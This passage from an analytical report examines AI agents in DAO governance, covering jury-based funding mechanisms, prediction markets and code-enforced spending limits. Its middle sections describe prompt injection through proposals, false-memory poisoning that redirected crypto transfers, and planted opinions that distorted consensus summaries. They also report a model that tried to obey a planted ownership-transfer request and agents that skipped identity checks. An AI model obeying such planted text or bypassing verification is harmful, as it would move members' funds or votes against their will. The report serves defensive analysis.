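| Main projects | 45 | 98 |
| Jurors | About 45 | About 50, of whom about 20 finished |
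| Judgements | About 650 to 700 | About 500 at the time of the report |
| Money for projects | $170,000 planned | $350,000 approved |

The planned figure for the trial comes from Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide*, which also mentions $80,000 in prizes for entrants. It is unclear whether the projects received their money, because the organisers' report says both that the winning model's list divided funds among the trial projects and that GG24 was the first round to use the method to distribute money. GG24 had not paid out at the time of the report, and the organisers planned to settle it after Gitcoin's next round.

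### How far the jurors agreed

The trial's jurors often disagreed about which of two projects was more valuable. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 people. Among Ethereum's main projects, exactly two jurors compared each of 60 pairs, and they chose the same project in 63% of them. Among the more varied dependencies, exactly two jurors compared each of 28 pairs, and they agreed on 89%.

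Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, and the margin of error on the 63% is about 12 points, so the agreement on the main projects was only just distinguishable from chance. Such low agreement between jurors limits how well any model can match them. Suppose each pair has a shared answer and jurors depart from it independently and at the same rate. Agreement of 63% then means that each juror gives the shared answer about 75% of the time, so a model that always gave it would still match a new juror only about 75% of the time.

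The analysis also concludes that jurors should make more judgements and spend less time on each, because longer thinking didn't improve decisions. The data don't really support this, because they show how thinking time relates to the size of the difference a juror reported, and there was no correct answer to compare that difference with.

Jurors were worse at saying how much better a project was. Niemerg found that their median answer was "5 times", but the ratios that best fitted all the answers had a median of only 1.8. Contradictions can cause such a gap. If jurors say A is worth five times B, B five times C, and A five times C, the first two answers imply A is worth 25 times C. The formula's best compromise makes A worth about 2.9 times B.

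With so few answers, a single juror can change the result. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez analysed the 407 comparisons by 37 jurors that entrants could see. Of the 321 pairs, 252 were judged by only one juror. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons changed the projects' weights by 33.5% on average, while removing the next most influential juror changed them by 5.5%. A DAO that adopted this method to escape the power of large token holders could give a single juror a great deal of power instead.

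### What the models learned

Gasquez had nine language models with web search compare pairs of projects, and turned their 612 comparisons into a list. The list held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest, although the models had learned nothing from the jurors' answers. This is encouraging because it suggests that general-purpose models rate these projects somewhat as the experts do.

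But the leaderboard was a poor guide to quality. Gasquez found that just adjusting the weights to fit the published answers would have earned a place in the top three. In the same thread, duemelin did much the same without using any information about the projects. A team that joined with five hours left took first place by fitting the answers meant for checking the models. The final ranking used hidden answers, and another entrant, kwachunling, fell from the provisional top ten to no points.

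The hidden answers exposed at least one model that had memorised the visible ones. But there were few hidden answers, and the late team complained that the organisers hadn't divided the answers as promised. Two-thirds of each juror's answers should have been visible, but the share was eight out of ten for one juror and about half for another. In such a small contest, the division could decide who wins. The organisers' report doesn't give the winning model's accuracy on the hidden answers, which is the figure a DAO would most need.

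In another Gitcoin contest, described in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, entrants had 36 hours to predict how a funding round would divide $1.5 million among its projects. The best of the 11 models had a typical error of 0.016 on each project's share, and the worst had 0.034. Random guessing would have given an error of about 0.04.

Random guessing is a weak baseline. It would be fairer to compare the models with a rule that gives each returning project its previous share, especially since the leading models relied partly on how many donors a project had and how much they had given in earlier rounds. The contest shows that a model can forecast where a crowd's money will go, but not whether the money went to the right projects.

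The retrospective suggests that organisers could use the winning model's list if fake accounts distort a vote, or choose among the vote, the model and a market. It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to stop organisers choosing whichever list favours their associates. Letting them choose would defeat the purpose of a fixed public rule, unless the DAO decided beforehand exactly when the model's list replaces the vote.

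### Betting on the jury

Deep Funding's organisers have since added prediction markets. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that a prize contest rewards people for submitting many lists under different names in the hope that one wins. In a market, people have to risk money on their predictions, and they can limit their bets to projects they know.

Each project has a token that pays out according to the share the jury gives the project. If the token costs 2 cents and a trader's model predicts that jurors will give the project 3%, the trader buys, which pushes the price up. At the end of the round, the market price determines the project's funding, and traders gain or lose depending on the jury's answers.

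There is little evidence on how well AI traders do. In the trial, the organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three made a small loss, but the report doesn't give results for the other two. The organisers also put about $44,000 into the market so that there was always someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. Part of the traders' profit may have come from the roughly $6,000 the organisers lost.

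Small markets are also cheap to distort. At the time of the organisers' report, traders had traded only $1,500 in a round that would distribute $350,000. Suppose a project deserves 1% of the funding, and its owner pushes the price to 2% just before the close by buying 10,000 tokens at an average of 1.5 cents. The tokens cost $150 and are worth $100 once the jury gives its answer, so the owner loses $50 on the trade but gains $3,500 in funding.

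The organisers reply that whenever someone tries to inflate a price, other traders can profit by betting against it. That is true, but in this example they would share only $50, which hardly pays for anyone's research. Putting more money into the market would make distortion more expensive, but it would also make the starting prices harder to move, even when they are wrong. The organisers acknowledge that the weights already depend too much on how much money is put in.

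### Futarchy

Buterin also discusses futarchy, an older idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Members vote on a measure of success, and traders bet on which decision would raise it. Deep Funding's traders bet on what people will say rather than on the effects of a decision.

For the $200,000 audit, members might choose the value of deposits in the lending service a year from now. One market predicts this value if the DAO hires the auditors, and another predicts it if the DAO doesn't. If the prices imply $52 million with the audit and $50 million without it, the DAO hires the auditors. It then cancels all trades in the second market, and a year later the first market pays out according to the actual deposits. AI agents could trade in both, and would lose money if they predicted badly.

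This rewards AI systems for finding information that a jury might miss. But as with any numerical target, they will ignore whatever the measure leaves out. The audit also might not be the cause of the $2 million difference. If traders think the DAO is more likely to hire auditors when it has found a serious flaw, they will expect lower deposits with an audit than without one. The market could then reject an audit that would have helped.

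MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, uses such markets to decide on proposals. But it is hard to tell from a DAO's own record whether its markets chose well, because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option. Deciding a small share of cases at random would provide a comparison, if members would accept it.

### Who picks the jury

Whoever controls which answers go into the mechanism can bias its results, even if the formula is fixed. The trial used invited jurors. GG24 let anyone with an Ethereum Name Service name take part, but a committee of three decides which answers count, based on jurors' written reasons. One member helps run the round, and the other two belong to the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects are among the candidates for funding. The organisers call the committee a stopgap, acknowledge its power and have asked for suggestions. There is no evidence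 that it has acted unfairly, but a DAO would want committee members with less at stake.

The organisers also influenced which projects could compete. The trial's winning model chose 80 of 201 new candidates. The organisers then removed those that were inactive or didn't fit the category, leaving 53. They added Deep Funding's own software to the list by hand.

Even an honest jury may not represent the community. The organisers' report describes Gitcoin's usual method, in which donations determine how a shared fund is divided, as measuring community preference, and Deep Funding as predicting expert judgement. A model that matched this jury perfectly would be aligned with a few dozen experts. Members may want that for technical questions, but they need to make that choice themselves.

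A DAO could instead draw jurors at random from its members, but a small random jury is unreliable on close questions. If members are split 55% to 45%, a jury of 31 will have the same majority as the membership only about 71% of the time. Most members would also know little about the projects. Yeung and colleagues suggest having analysts study a project in depth and jurors decide after reading what the analysts found. Random jurors could then apply the community's priorities to the facts the analysts supply.

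Finding willing jurors is harder than designing the questions. Jurors liked the project summaries in Niemerg's software, and its launch attracted plenty of attention, including a repost from Buterin, but only about 20 people completed the process. Most of the useful answers came after organisers contacted people personally or sat down with them. Niemerg therefore recommends that each project supply a juror before it can receive money. This would bring in knowledgeable people, but everyone on such a jury would have a financial interest in the result. Excluding jurors from comparisons that involve their own projects would help, although they could still mark down close rivals.

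### Fitting the jury without serving its purpose

An entrant succeeds by predicting what jurors will say, which isn't always the same as finding out which projects are valuable. Niemerg's software shows maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, a list of its dependencies with weights that an AI has already filled in, so they only have to correct the ones they disagree with. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, assumed that most maintainers would change only a few weights and made the suggested weights the most important input to a model. The model may well predict the jury's answers, but mostly by predicting what another AI suggested.

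The comparisons between main projects have a similar problem. Next to each pair, jurors see an AI's choice, with a factor and an explanation. Niemerg had instructed this AI to depart less than 10% of the time from scores by Gasquez, who had competed in the trial. The suggestions were meant to give jurors a sense of scale, and they may reduce wild answers such as "999 times". But if jurors tend to accept them, the AI partly determines the jurors' answers. Showing the suggestions to only a random half of the jurors would reveal how much the suggestions change the answers.

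In a second entry in that thread, Anas also reports that the jury didn't give higher weights to projects on which many others depend. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), but with 98 projects that can't be distinguished from zero. Anas dropped this information from the model. That was sensible for winning the contest, and the jury may be right to prefer a major program to a small component inside it. But if the jury had given neglected components too little weight, the contest would have trained the models to do the same.

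### Decisions that can't become comparisons

The method needs many similar questions, so that results from a sample can be generalised to the rest. It therefore suits a DAO that divides grants among hundreds of projects. A merger or a change to the DAO's constitution is a single question, and if a jury has to answer it anyway, the models add nothing.

Comparisons also show only relative value. Jurors can say that project B deserves twice as much as project A without saying whether the DAO should spend $10,000, $1 million or nothing on them. And a project that needs $50,000 to hire a developer may achieve nothing with $20,000, even if that is its fair share.

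A project's value can depend on which other projects are funded, and comparisons between projects can miss this. Suppose three firms offer to audit the same code, and jurors consider each audit more valuable than most other projects. A DAO that allocated funding based on these answers would pay for all three audits, although it needs only one. Organisers could group the audits into a single item, but they would then be making part of the decision themselves.

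Even with suitable questions, a DAO has to choose a formula, and the choice affects who gets paid. *Deep Funding*, a page on Gasquez's site, says that in the pilot, which used the Huber loss, the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals received 30%, more than jurors thought reasonable. duemelin's fit to the published answers, using squared errors, gave the same repository about 17%. The pilot and the fit may also have used different data. Members should approve the formula before they can see whom it benefits.

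### Forcing a ruling

Yeung and colleagues respond to several of these objections. Anyone who thinks a weight is wrong can bet against it or pay for a jury to examine it, and the jury's ruling can replace the market's figure. Large price swings can also trigger a review. The organisers expect few paid reviews because the threat of one should discourage manipulation. They also suggest hiding the jurors' identities while trading is open, so that traders predict a project's value rather than particular jurors' biases. But jurors then can't build a public reputation, which Gasquez's page recommends as a way to keep them careful.

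Someone has to be willing to pay for the challenge. Suppose a project has inflated its share by $2,000 and a review costs $500. If the correction is split among the other projects in proportion to their shares, a project with 1% recovers about $20, so no project has enough reason to pay for a review that benefits them all. A DAO could refund successful challengers, perhaps from deposits that projects forfeit when a jury finds their weights inflated.

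The ruling also needs more than one or two jurors. If each juror gives the shared answer 75% of the time, as the trial's agreement on the main projects suggests, a majority of five independent jurors will give it about 90% of the time. That rate is reasonable for disputed weights, but using five jurors for each of thousands of routine weights would be far too expensive.

Reviews can correct individual weights, but they don't show that the whole system is worth its cost. In *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, Gasquez (2025) points out that nobody knows whether such mechanisms do better than a simple list that an expert writes in ten minutes. Gasquez proposes scoring rival lists against jurors' comparisons. A DAO could recruit a new jury after the contest and score four lists against its answers: the winning model's, the expert's, one with equal shares, and one fitted directly to the first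 jury's answers. If the directly fitted list did as well as the winning model's, the DAO could pay more jurors instead of running a contest.

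## How agents can be manipulated through proposals, memory and votes

The errors described so far were mostly accidents, but once an agent controls votes or money, people have a reason to cause errors on purpose. This is hard to prevent in a DAO. Ballandies and colleagues explain that anyone can join, discussions take place on open platforms under pseudonyms, and all governance information is public. These features encourage participation, but they also let a stranger write text that the agent has to read, and the stranger has little to lose if an attempt fails.

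An attacker can profit immediately. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) points out that a manipulated agent may approve a payment or sign a transfer within a single interaction. Blockchain transfers are normally irreversible, whereas a bank might be able to reverse a fraudulent transfer.

An agent's past choices are also public. CyberGov publishes the reasons for its votes, so an attacker can learn which arguments the system accepts. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can use, the attacker can also test arguments on that model in private. A DAO could hide the agent's instructions and reasons, but its members would then know less about how the agent votes.

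### Text that an agent obeys

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes the problem to models' inability to reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content. The attacker can write to the model, which is direct injection, or put the text in a document or web page that the model later retrieves, which is indirect injection. Indirect injection is the greater worry in a DAO because the agent's job is to read strangers' proposals and forum posts. If the agent can also vote or pay, text planted in the $200,000 audit proposal might lead it to do either, even when it was only asked to summarise the proposal.

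The standard defence is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. In a DAO, the same text can move from one to the other. A proposal to raise the agent's spending limit is untrusted while members are voting on it, but becomes part of the agent's mandate if it passes. The agent therefore has to check the result in the governance contract and ignore any forum post that claims the proposal passed. Votes held off the blockchain are harder to check. *Slaying the Dragon* lists possible problems, including parallel votes on several platforms and databases that someone could tamper with.

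Separation also can't be complete, because a proposal is supposed to influence the vote. The agent should weigh the proposer's reasons without following any orders, but a forceful argument can look much like an order.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) showed that a social media reply can make an agent release funds. They connected an agent built with ElizaOS, a popular framework for crypto agents, to a social media account and a wallet, and had it post and answer replies. When a reply asked for money, the agent sent 0.001 ETH, a small amount of Ethereum's currency, first on a test network and then with real funds. The researchers used their own money, but nothing in the agent's software would have stopped a thief. Labelling outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it blocked this particular attack.

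A larger payout came from Freysa, a public game in which people paid to message an AI agent instructed never to release its prize money. In November 2024, after 481 failed attempts, a player persuaded it to hand over about $47,000. This wasn't a theft, since the organisers had invited people to try, but it shows that repeated attempts can work. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An executing agent that resists 99% of attacks is therefore not safe on a forum where posting is free.

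Current models resist more of these attacks. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) had two Claude models operate a test wallet on ten tasks each, six of which contained planted text. One of these six included a governance post with a request to transfer ownership. The larger model, Opus 5.5, declined. The smaller one, Haiku, reported that it had tried to comply, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the action. Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service supposedly for moving assets between blockchains. Each model attempted each task only once, so the test can't establish success rates. Ghosh also told the models that they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

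### One planted opinion in a consensus statement

A community agent might summarise a forum discussion and treat the summary as the community's view. Gudiño-Rosero tested how far a single planted comment can distort such a summary. The data came from a 2023 UK experiment in which small groups wrote opinions on public policy and a language model drafted a statement for each group. Gudiño-Rosero used 301 questions that began with "Should", each with three to six opinions, keeping 62 for testing and using the other 239 to develop defences.

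A separate classifier labelled each opinion and statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. The researchers then replaced one opinion in each group with an attack and had seven models write new statements. The models came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and a Swiss university project. All were small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

Even without an attack, the statements often failed to reflect the majority position. The match rate was 36.9% for statements written by Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, 40.1% for the Swiss model Apertus, 43.8% for the system from the original UK experiment and 44.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. A mismatch isn't necessarily a flaw in a statement meant to express common ground, which may be deliberately ambiguous. But an agent that voted based on these statements would often misrepresent the majority.

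To measure the effect of attacks, the study kept only cases where the original statement matched the majority, leaving about 35,500 pairs of statements with and without an attack. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into support. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposition. The models were therefore easiest to manipulate when opinion was finely balanced, which is also when an agent's vote is most likely to decide the result.

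Attacks phrased as commands, or as claims that agreement was impossible, worked better than emotional appeals, false experts or invented statistics. This suggests that the models' tendency to confuse opinions with instructions was a bigger problem than gullibility. In nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties. The same weakness might help some factions in a DAO more than others, although nobody can predict which ones from results about British parties.

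Gudiño-Rosero then tested a three-part defence on only one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. First, a detector based on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-SafeGuard deleted the opinions it identified as attacks. Next, other models reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons. Finally, the researchers trained LLaMA to list the participants' positions and work out the majority before writing the statement.

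| Defence | Statements whose position changed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and simplified opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, simplified opinions and training to count positions | 20.2% |

Training the model to reason about the count accounts for more than half of the improvement. Giving an untrained model a calculator for the count reduced the rate to 29.6%, while two training methods designed to resist injections left it at 46% to 47%. A drawback of the full defence is that it changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

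The small gain from the detector is surprising, since it caught 99.3% of the attacks and didn't flag any genuine opinions. If almost no attacks got through, most of the remaining 47.7% must have another cause. The most likely cause is that LLaMA is bad at working out a majority, so its statement can change when one opinion disappears. The 57.9% figure therefore probably overstates the attacks' effect, though they clearly had some, because the statements moved in the direction the attacker wanted. Replacing an opinion with a harmless comment would have been a useful control.

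The defence may also do worse against attackers who know about it. The study tested a narrow range of attacks, all in ordinary language, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that any published detector gives attackers something to practise on. If a DAO only needs to know how many commenters support a proposal, it could avoid part of the problem by having a model classify each comment separately and an ordinary program count the results. A planted comment could then corrupt only its own label.

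### False memories

An agent that remembers past conversations can serve a member better, but an attacker may be able to change what it remembers. Patlan and colleagues found that ElizaOS kept conversations from all its users and platforms in one database. They planted a false record through a chat service, and when another user later requested a transfer on a different platform, the agent sent it to the attacker's address. The attacker didn't need to be present for the transfer. The warning labels that had blocked the earlier attack didn't help, because the agent treated its stored history as reliable.

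The researchers also built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks, including submitting DAO proposals and voting on them. They compared attacks through outside text with attacks through false memories on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of them, resisted nearly all the attacks through outside text, but 55.1% of the false memories worked. All four models date from early 2025 or before. The 55.1% is the success rate once an attacker has altered the memory, not the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish.

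Telling the models to be cautious, or to ask the user before any financial transaction, greatly reduced attacks through outside text but did much less against false memories. The DAO tasks used the subtlest false memories, and agents often acted on them despite instructions to ask for confirmation. An agent may treat confirmation as unnecessary if its memory records that the user has already approved the action.

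Additional training worked much better. Patlan and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples of false memories and tested it on 31 simple tasks with 121 attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still did what its user wanted in 85.1% of cases, up from 44.6%. But each of these tasks took a single step. Voting on a proposal may require an agent to read several documents and combine them with a member's preferences, so a false memory could affect the vote in more ways.

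A false memory could last a long time in a personal agent. Few Habermolt users corrected their agents, so many DAO members might not notice a false entry that lists them as supporters of a particular delegate. One remedy is to record where each memory came from and keep each user's memories separate. The agent could also require a signature from the member's wallet before changing their voting instructions, as Snapshot does for votes.

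Agents that share a library of documents have a similar weakness. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one false entry can mislead any agent that retrieves it. If agents can also add entries, a misled agent may write more false entries that mislead other agents.

### Why one text can work on many agents

Agents that run on the same model all read the same proposal and may all respond to it in the same way. An attacker can test many versions of a proposal in private and publish only the one that works. A con artist who targets people, by contrast, usually has to persuade them one at a time, and someone who sees through the trick can warn the rest.

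Suppose 10,000 members with equal votes consider a harmful proposal that 3,000 support. If 4,000 members use agents that run on the same model, and their views are typical of the whole group, 2,800 of those agents should vote "no". A text that makes all 2,800 vote "yes" instead gives the proposal 5,800 votes, and it passes. If only 2,500 members use that model, the same text changes 1,750 votes, and the proposal fails with 4,750 votes in favour.

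More generally, if *p* is the true share of support and *m* is the share of votes cast by agents on the vulnerable model, a completely successful attack raises support to *p* + *m*(1 − *p*). The attacker wins a majority when:

*m* > (0.5 − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

With 30% support, the attacker needs a model that casts just under 29% of the votes. With 45% support, about 9% is enough. In practice some agents would resist, because they have different instructions and memories, so the attacker would need a larger share.

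Using several models doesn't rule out such an attack, because all seven models in the consensus-statement experiment were vulnerable to the same collection of texts.

### Captured votes

Agents expose a DAO to new risks from prompt injection and false memories. DAOs were already vulnerable to vote capture, in which someone gains control of enough votes to pass a harmful proposal. This can happen even if every agent represents its member perfectly.

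One way to manipulate a vote is to borrow voting power. In April 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a stablecoin, using a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency and used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the voting power, enough to pass an emergency proposal immediately and empty the project's reserves. The attacker kept roughly $80 million, and the project lost about $180 million in total. The attack worked within the project's rules and did not involve an AI agent.

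A DAO can stop people from voting with flash-loaned tokens by counting only tokens that members held before voting began, or by requiring members to lock their tokens. According to Pahari and colleagues, 15 of the 36 large DAOs that require registration make holders lock tokens to register. Neither rule stops someone with enough money from buying tokens and waiting.

Low registration can make it cheap to buy control of a vote. In September 2025, holders of Goldfinch, a lending DAO, had registered only 0.43% of its tokens for voting, although about 82% were freely tradable. Anyone who bought and registered slightly more than 0.43% could outvote all the registered holders, unless others registered in time or the vote fell short of a quorum. Agents could help by encouraging their members to register, and then by voting regularly. If holders had registered 40% of the tokens, an attacker would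 need about a hundred times as many.

Bribery is another way to capture a vote. Suppose a proposal would take $1 million from the treasury of a DAO with 10 million tokens. If each token represents an equal claim on the treasury, a member with 1,000 tokens would lose $100. But if this member's vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, selling it has an expected cost of only 10 cents, so the member can expect to profit from a $1 bribe. An attacker could buy 500,000 votes from 500 such members for $500, and those members would together lose $50,000 if the proposal passed.

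People face the same temptation, but finding and paying 500 of them takes effort. Agents could negotiate the deals in seconds, and a smart contract could pay them on proof of the vote. An agent instructed to maximise its member's income might well accept such a deal. When deciding whether to ask the member, an agent should treat the member's vote as decisive. If it did the same when offered a deal, it would refuse anything below $100.

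False identities can decide a headcount vote but have little direct effect on a token-weighted one. They can also make an unpopular idea look popular on a forum. Patlan and colleagues warn that fake accounts could create enthusiasm for a token and trick a trading agent into buying it. The same method could mislead a community agent that, like DAO-AI, estimates support partly from forum comments. Language models let one person write hundreds of different comments at almost no cost. Commenters could prove with a wallet signature that they hold tokens, but a signature doesn't show that two wallets have different owners.

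### Agents as guards

Agents can also look for attacks. Beanstalk's attacker submitted the harmful proposal about a day before the vote, and an agent could have examined it at any time in between. A warning might not have helped, though, because the borrowed votes would still have outnumbered everyone else's.

Checking that a proposal's code matches its description is particularly useful. If the audit proposal describes a $200,000 payment to a firm but its code sends $2 million to another address, an ordinary program can detect the difference, provided that the proposer entered the amount and address in a standard form. A language model could help when the description is in prose. Xia and colleagues describe AgentDAO, which translates a plain-language request into proposal code. A DAO could use such a system to produce its own version of the code and compare it with the proposer's. The survey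 also mentions VOPPA, a proposed group of agents with different perspectives that would anticipate hostile takeovers and attempts to exploit low turnout.

The closest measurement of how well AI detects harmful code concerns wallet transactions rather than DAO proposals. Ghosh had Claude Opus 5.5 review 60 harmful and 60 harmless scenarios, and it stopped 58.3% of the harmful ones. A code-based guard, which simulates each transaction and enforces fixed rules about its results, stopped 93.3%. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the gap might be smaller for other attacks.

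The AI reviewer recognised every trade that lacked protection against price manipulation before any harm had occurred, but it approved every deposit into a fake bridge because the transaction looked the same as a real deposit. Simulation results helped it recognise fake exchanges and reduced its false alarms from 15% to 2%. But they also led it to approve all five transactions involving a contract that the attacker could change after the check, compared with two of the five without simulation.

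In a DAO, the timelock before a payment gives an attacker time to alter a contract that the proposal relies on, so a guard should repeat the check just before the payment.

False alarms could also make an AI reviewer hard to use. Suppose ten out of 10,000 proposals are malicious, and the reviewer performs as it did in Ghosh's test with simulation results. It would catch about six of the malicious proposals and wrongly flag about 200 harmless ones. About 97% of its warnings would be mistaken, and members might stop reading them. The reviewer could wrongly flag fewer ordinary proposals, since some of Ghosh's harmless scenarios were deliberately difficult, but a DAO would need to measure the false alarm rate before relying on the warnings.

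An injection can also manipulate the reviewer, because the reviewer reads what the attacker wrote. It would be safer for the reviewer to describe what the code does before seeing the proposer's explanation, then compare the two. It should also run on a different model from most of the voting agents, because a text that fools both would stop the reviewer from warning about the proposal and the agents from opposing it.

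## Limiting, checking and revoking an agent's powers

An agent that misreads its mandate or obeys a planted instruction can still do only what its permissions allow. A DAO can write those permissions into a smart contract, which rejects a forbidden transaction whatever the agent concludes. An instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents occasionally agreed to skip their procedure for verifying each other's identity.

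### Limits in code

Suppose the lending service has approved the $200,000 audit and lets an executing agent pay the firm in instalments. It could combine several limits:

| Limit | Rule for the audit agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | At most $10,000 a day | The agent pays $10,000 a day for bad work |
| Permitted actions | Transfers only to the audit firm's address | The agent pays before the firm has done the work |
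| Timelock | Two days' wait before each payment | Nobody looks at the payment in time |
| Veto | A council can cancel a waiting payment | The council makes the same mistake as the agent |
| Expiry date | Authority ends after 90 days | The damage happens before then |

The list of permitted actions does the most to prevent theft. If planted text makes the agent try to pay an unlisted recipient, the contract rejects the transfer. But only members should be able to change the list, because an agent that can add recipients or raise its own cap has no real limits.

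A contract can check addresses, amounts and dates, but not whether an audit is any good, so the DAO could require two members who have read the report to sign before the agent can pay the last instalment. The council should be able to veto payments but not make them. A dishonest council could then delay the auditors' money or an urgent repair, but it couldn't take the funds.

Limits that work separately can fail in combination. Xia and colleagues therefore require that a forbidden transaction never take effect, even if the agent tries to achieve the same result through several permitted ones. They cite an audit by the security firm Quantstamp that found two serious flaws in software for this kind of account. In one, the holder of a temporary key with a spending limit could empty the account, because a check ran before the payments and did not account for changes between them. In the other,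 a coding error gave all temporary keys the same permissions.

The first kind of flaw could arise if a contract updates the day's total only after a batch of payments has finished. An agent with a $10,000 daily cap could then put 20 payments of $9,000 in one batch. Each would pass the check, and $180,000 would leave the treasury. Xia and colleagues found no tools that can formally prove such combinations of rules safe, and none of the six delegation standards they evaluated was final. A DAO therefore has good reason to keep its limits few and simple.

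### A ceiling on agents' votes

A DAO might also want to limit how much of the vote agents control. Xia and colleagues define this limit, which they call bounded influence, as:

Σ *w*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *τ* × Σ *w*(*p*, *s*)

The first sum covers every AI agent *a* that votes, and the second covers every participant *p*, human or AI. The voting weight *w* depends on the state of the blockchain, *s*. The DAO chooses the fraction *τ*, between 0 and 1. If *τ* is 0.2, agents can have at most a fifth of the total voting power. Xia and colleagues report that no current DAO enforces such a ceiling.

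A DAO that wanted one would have to decide what the total includes. If it includes all 10 million of the lending service's tokens, a 20% ceiling allows agents 2 million votes, far more than the 700,000 that members cast on the audit in the first example. If it includes only votes cast, the ceiling depends on how many humans vote. When humans cast *H* votes, agents can cast at most:

*τH* / (1 − *τ*)

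If agents were capped at 175,000 votes alongside 700,000 human votes, turnout would rise from 7% to only 8.75%, and the DAO would lose most of the participation that agents were supposed to bring. If agents tried to cast 1.75 million votes, the DAO could stay within the cap by counting each at a tenth of its weight, but the agents' owners would then have a strong reason to hide that they use them.

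Xia and colleagues point out that a ceiling on AI voting power requires a reliable way to tell AI voters from human ones, which no current standard provides. Without one, people could easily hide that an agent is voting for them. Some identity systems check that each account belongs to a different person, but a verified person can still let an agent decide how to vote. A separate limit on each agent wouldn't work either, because an owner could divide their tokens among many agents.

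A DAO can already set a narrower limit on the votes it lends from its own treasury, because it knows how many it lends and doesn't need to identify anyone. One proposal would have cut Event Horizon's borrowed votes on Arbitrum from 7 million to 100,000.

### Losses before revocation

Members can take back an agent's authority, but it may keep spending while they find the problem and vote. A simple estimate of how much it could spend in that time is:

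exposure = daily cap × (days to notice + days to vote + days to execute)

If the cap is $10,000 a day and the three steps take 3, 5 and 2 days, the exposure is 10 × $10,000 = $100,000, or half the price of the audit.

If a council can suspend the agent as soon as someone notices a problem, the exposure falls to $30,000, and members can still take five days to decide whether to remove it permanently. A timelock makes sense when a DAO gives an agent new powers, because it gives members time to object, but delaying a revocation keeps a faulty agent in place.

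If the daily cap resets at midnight, ten full days can span 11 calendar days, which raises the maximum to $110,000. Ten agents with the same cap and the same fault could spend ten times as much. A fixed total budget can lower the maximum. If only $60,000 remains, the agent can't spend more than that, however long the vote takes.

The formula counts only direct spending, so it misses some of the worst losses. An agent that can adjust settings but not make payments has zero exposure under it, yet a wrong setting can be very expensive. In the Moonwell case, the oracle error valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12 and set off a chain of forced sales. A DAO could let its agent move an interest rate by at most one percentage point a day, within a fixed range. The agent shouldn't be allowed to make changes that nobody can undo, such as giving up the power to update a contract.

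Cancelling an agent's key may also fail to cancel permissions the agent has already granted, such as authorising another address to withdraw money later. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralised systems could create agents that nobody can stop. A DAO can reduce this danger by keeping its money in the treasury contract until each payment, because revocation doesn't recover funds the agent has already moved to a wallet it controls.

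An agent can also do harm through many small acts without ever exceeding its cap. Suppose it makes $10,000 of payments a day and overpays by 5%. It loses $500 a day, or $182,500 if nobody notices for a year. The three days allowed for noticing a problem were an assumption that no contract can guarantee. A 90-day expiry date would limit this loss to $45,000, provided that members examine the payments before renewing the agent's authority.

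### What cryptography can prove about a vote

Spending limits don't show members how an agent reached its decision. Suppose a community agent votes against the audit, and some members suspect that its operator secretly changed the model. Before the vote, the operator could have published a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model, the mandate and the proposal without revealing them. The operator could then prove that the vote came from running that model on that mandate and proposal.

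Trusted hardware does this with the least extra computation. A protected area of the processor runs the program where other software on the machine can't inspect or alter it, and signs a statement linking the output to the program. According to Allen and colleagues, Nvidia's version slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and barely slows one with 70 billion. Members have to trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the machine, because current server designs don't protect against physical attacks. Attackers can break some designs with software alone. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let them extract secrets and forge the signed statements.

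A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than trusted hardware, to show that the committed model produced the vote. It can do this without revealing the model's parameters or a member's instructions. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes 150 seconds for each piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, proving a vote with a 200-piece explanation would take more than eight hours.

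Eight hours is far too long for trading but acceptable for a vote that stays open for five days. However, the approach is hard to scale. The DAO might have 10,000 personal agents, and Allen and colleagues consider such proofs several orders of magnitude too expensive for the most advanced models. Proof systems also usually round the model's numbers to save work. Rounding can change the model's answers, so the DAO should test and approve the rounded version it will use.

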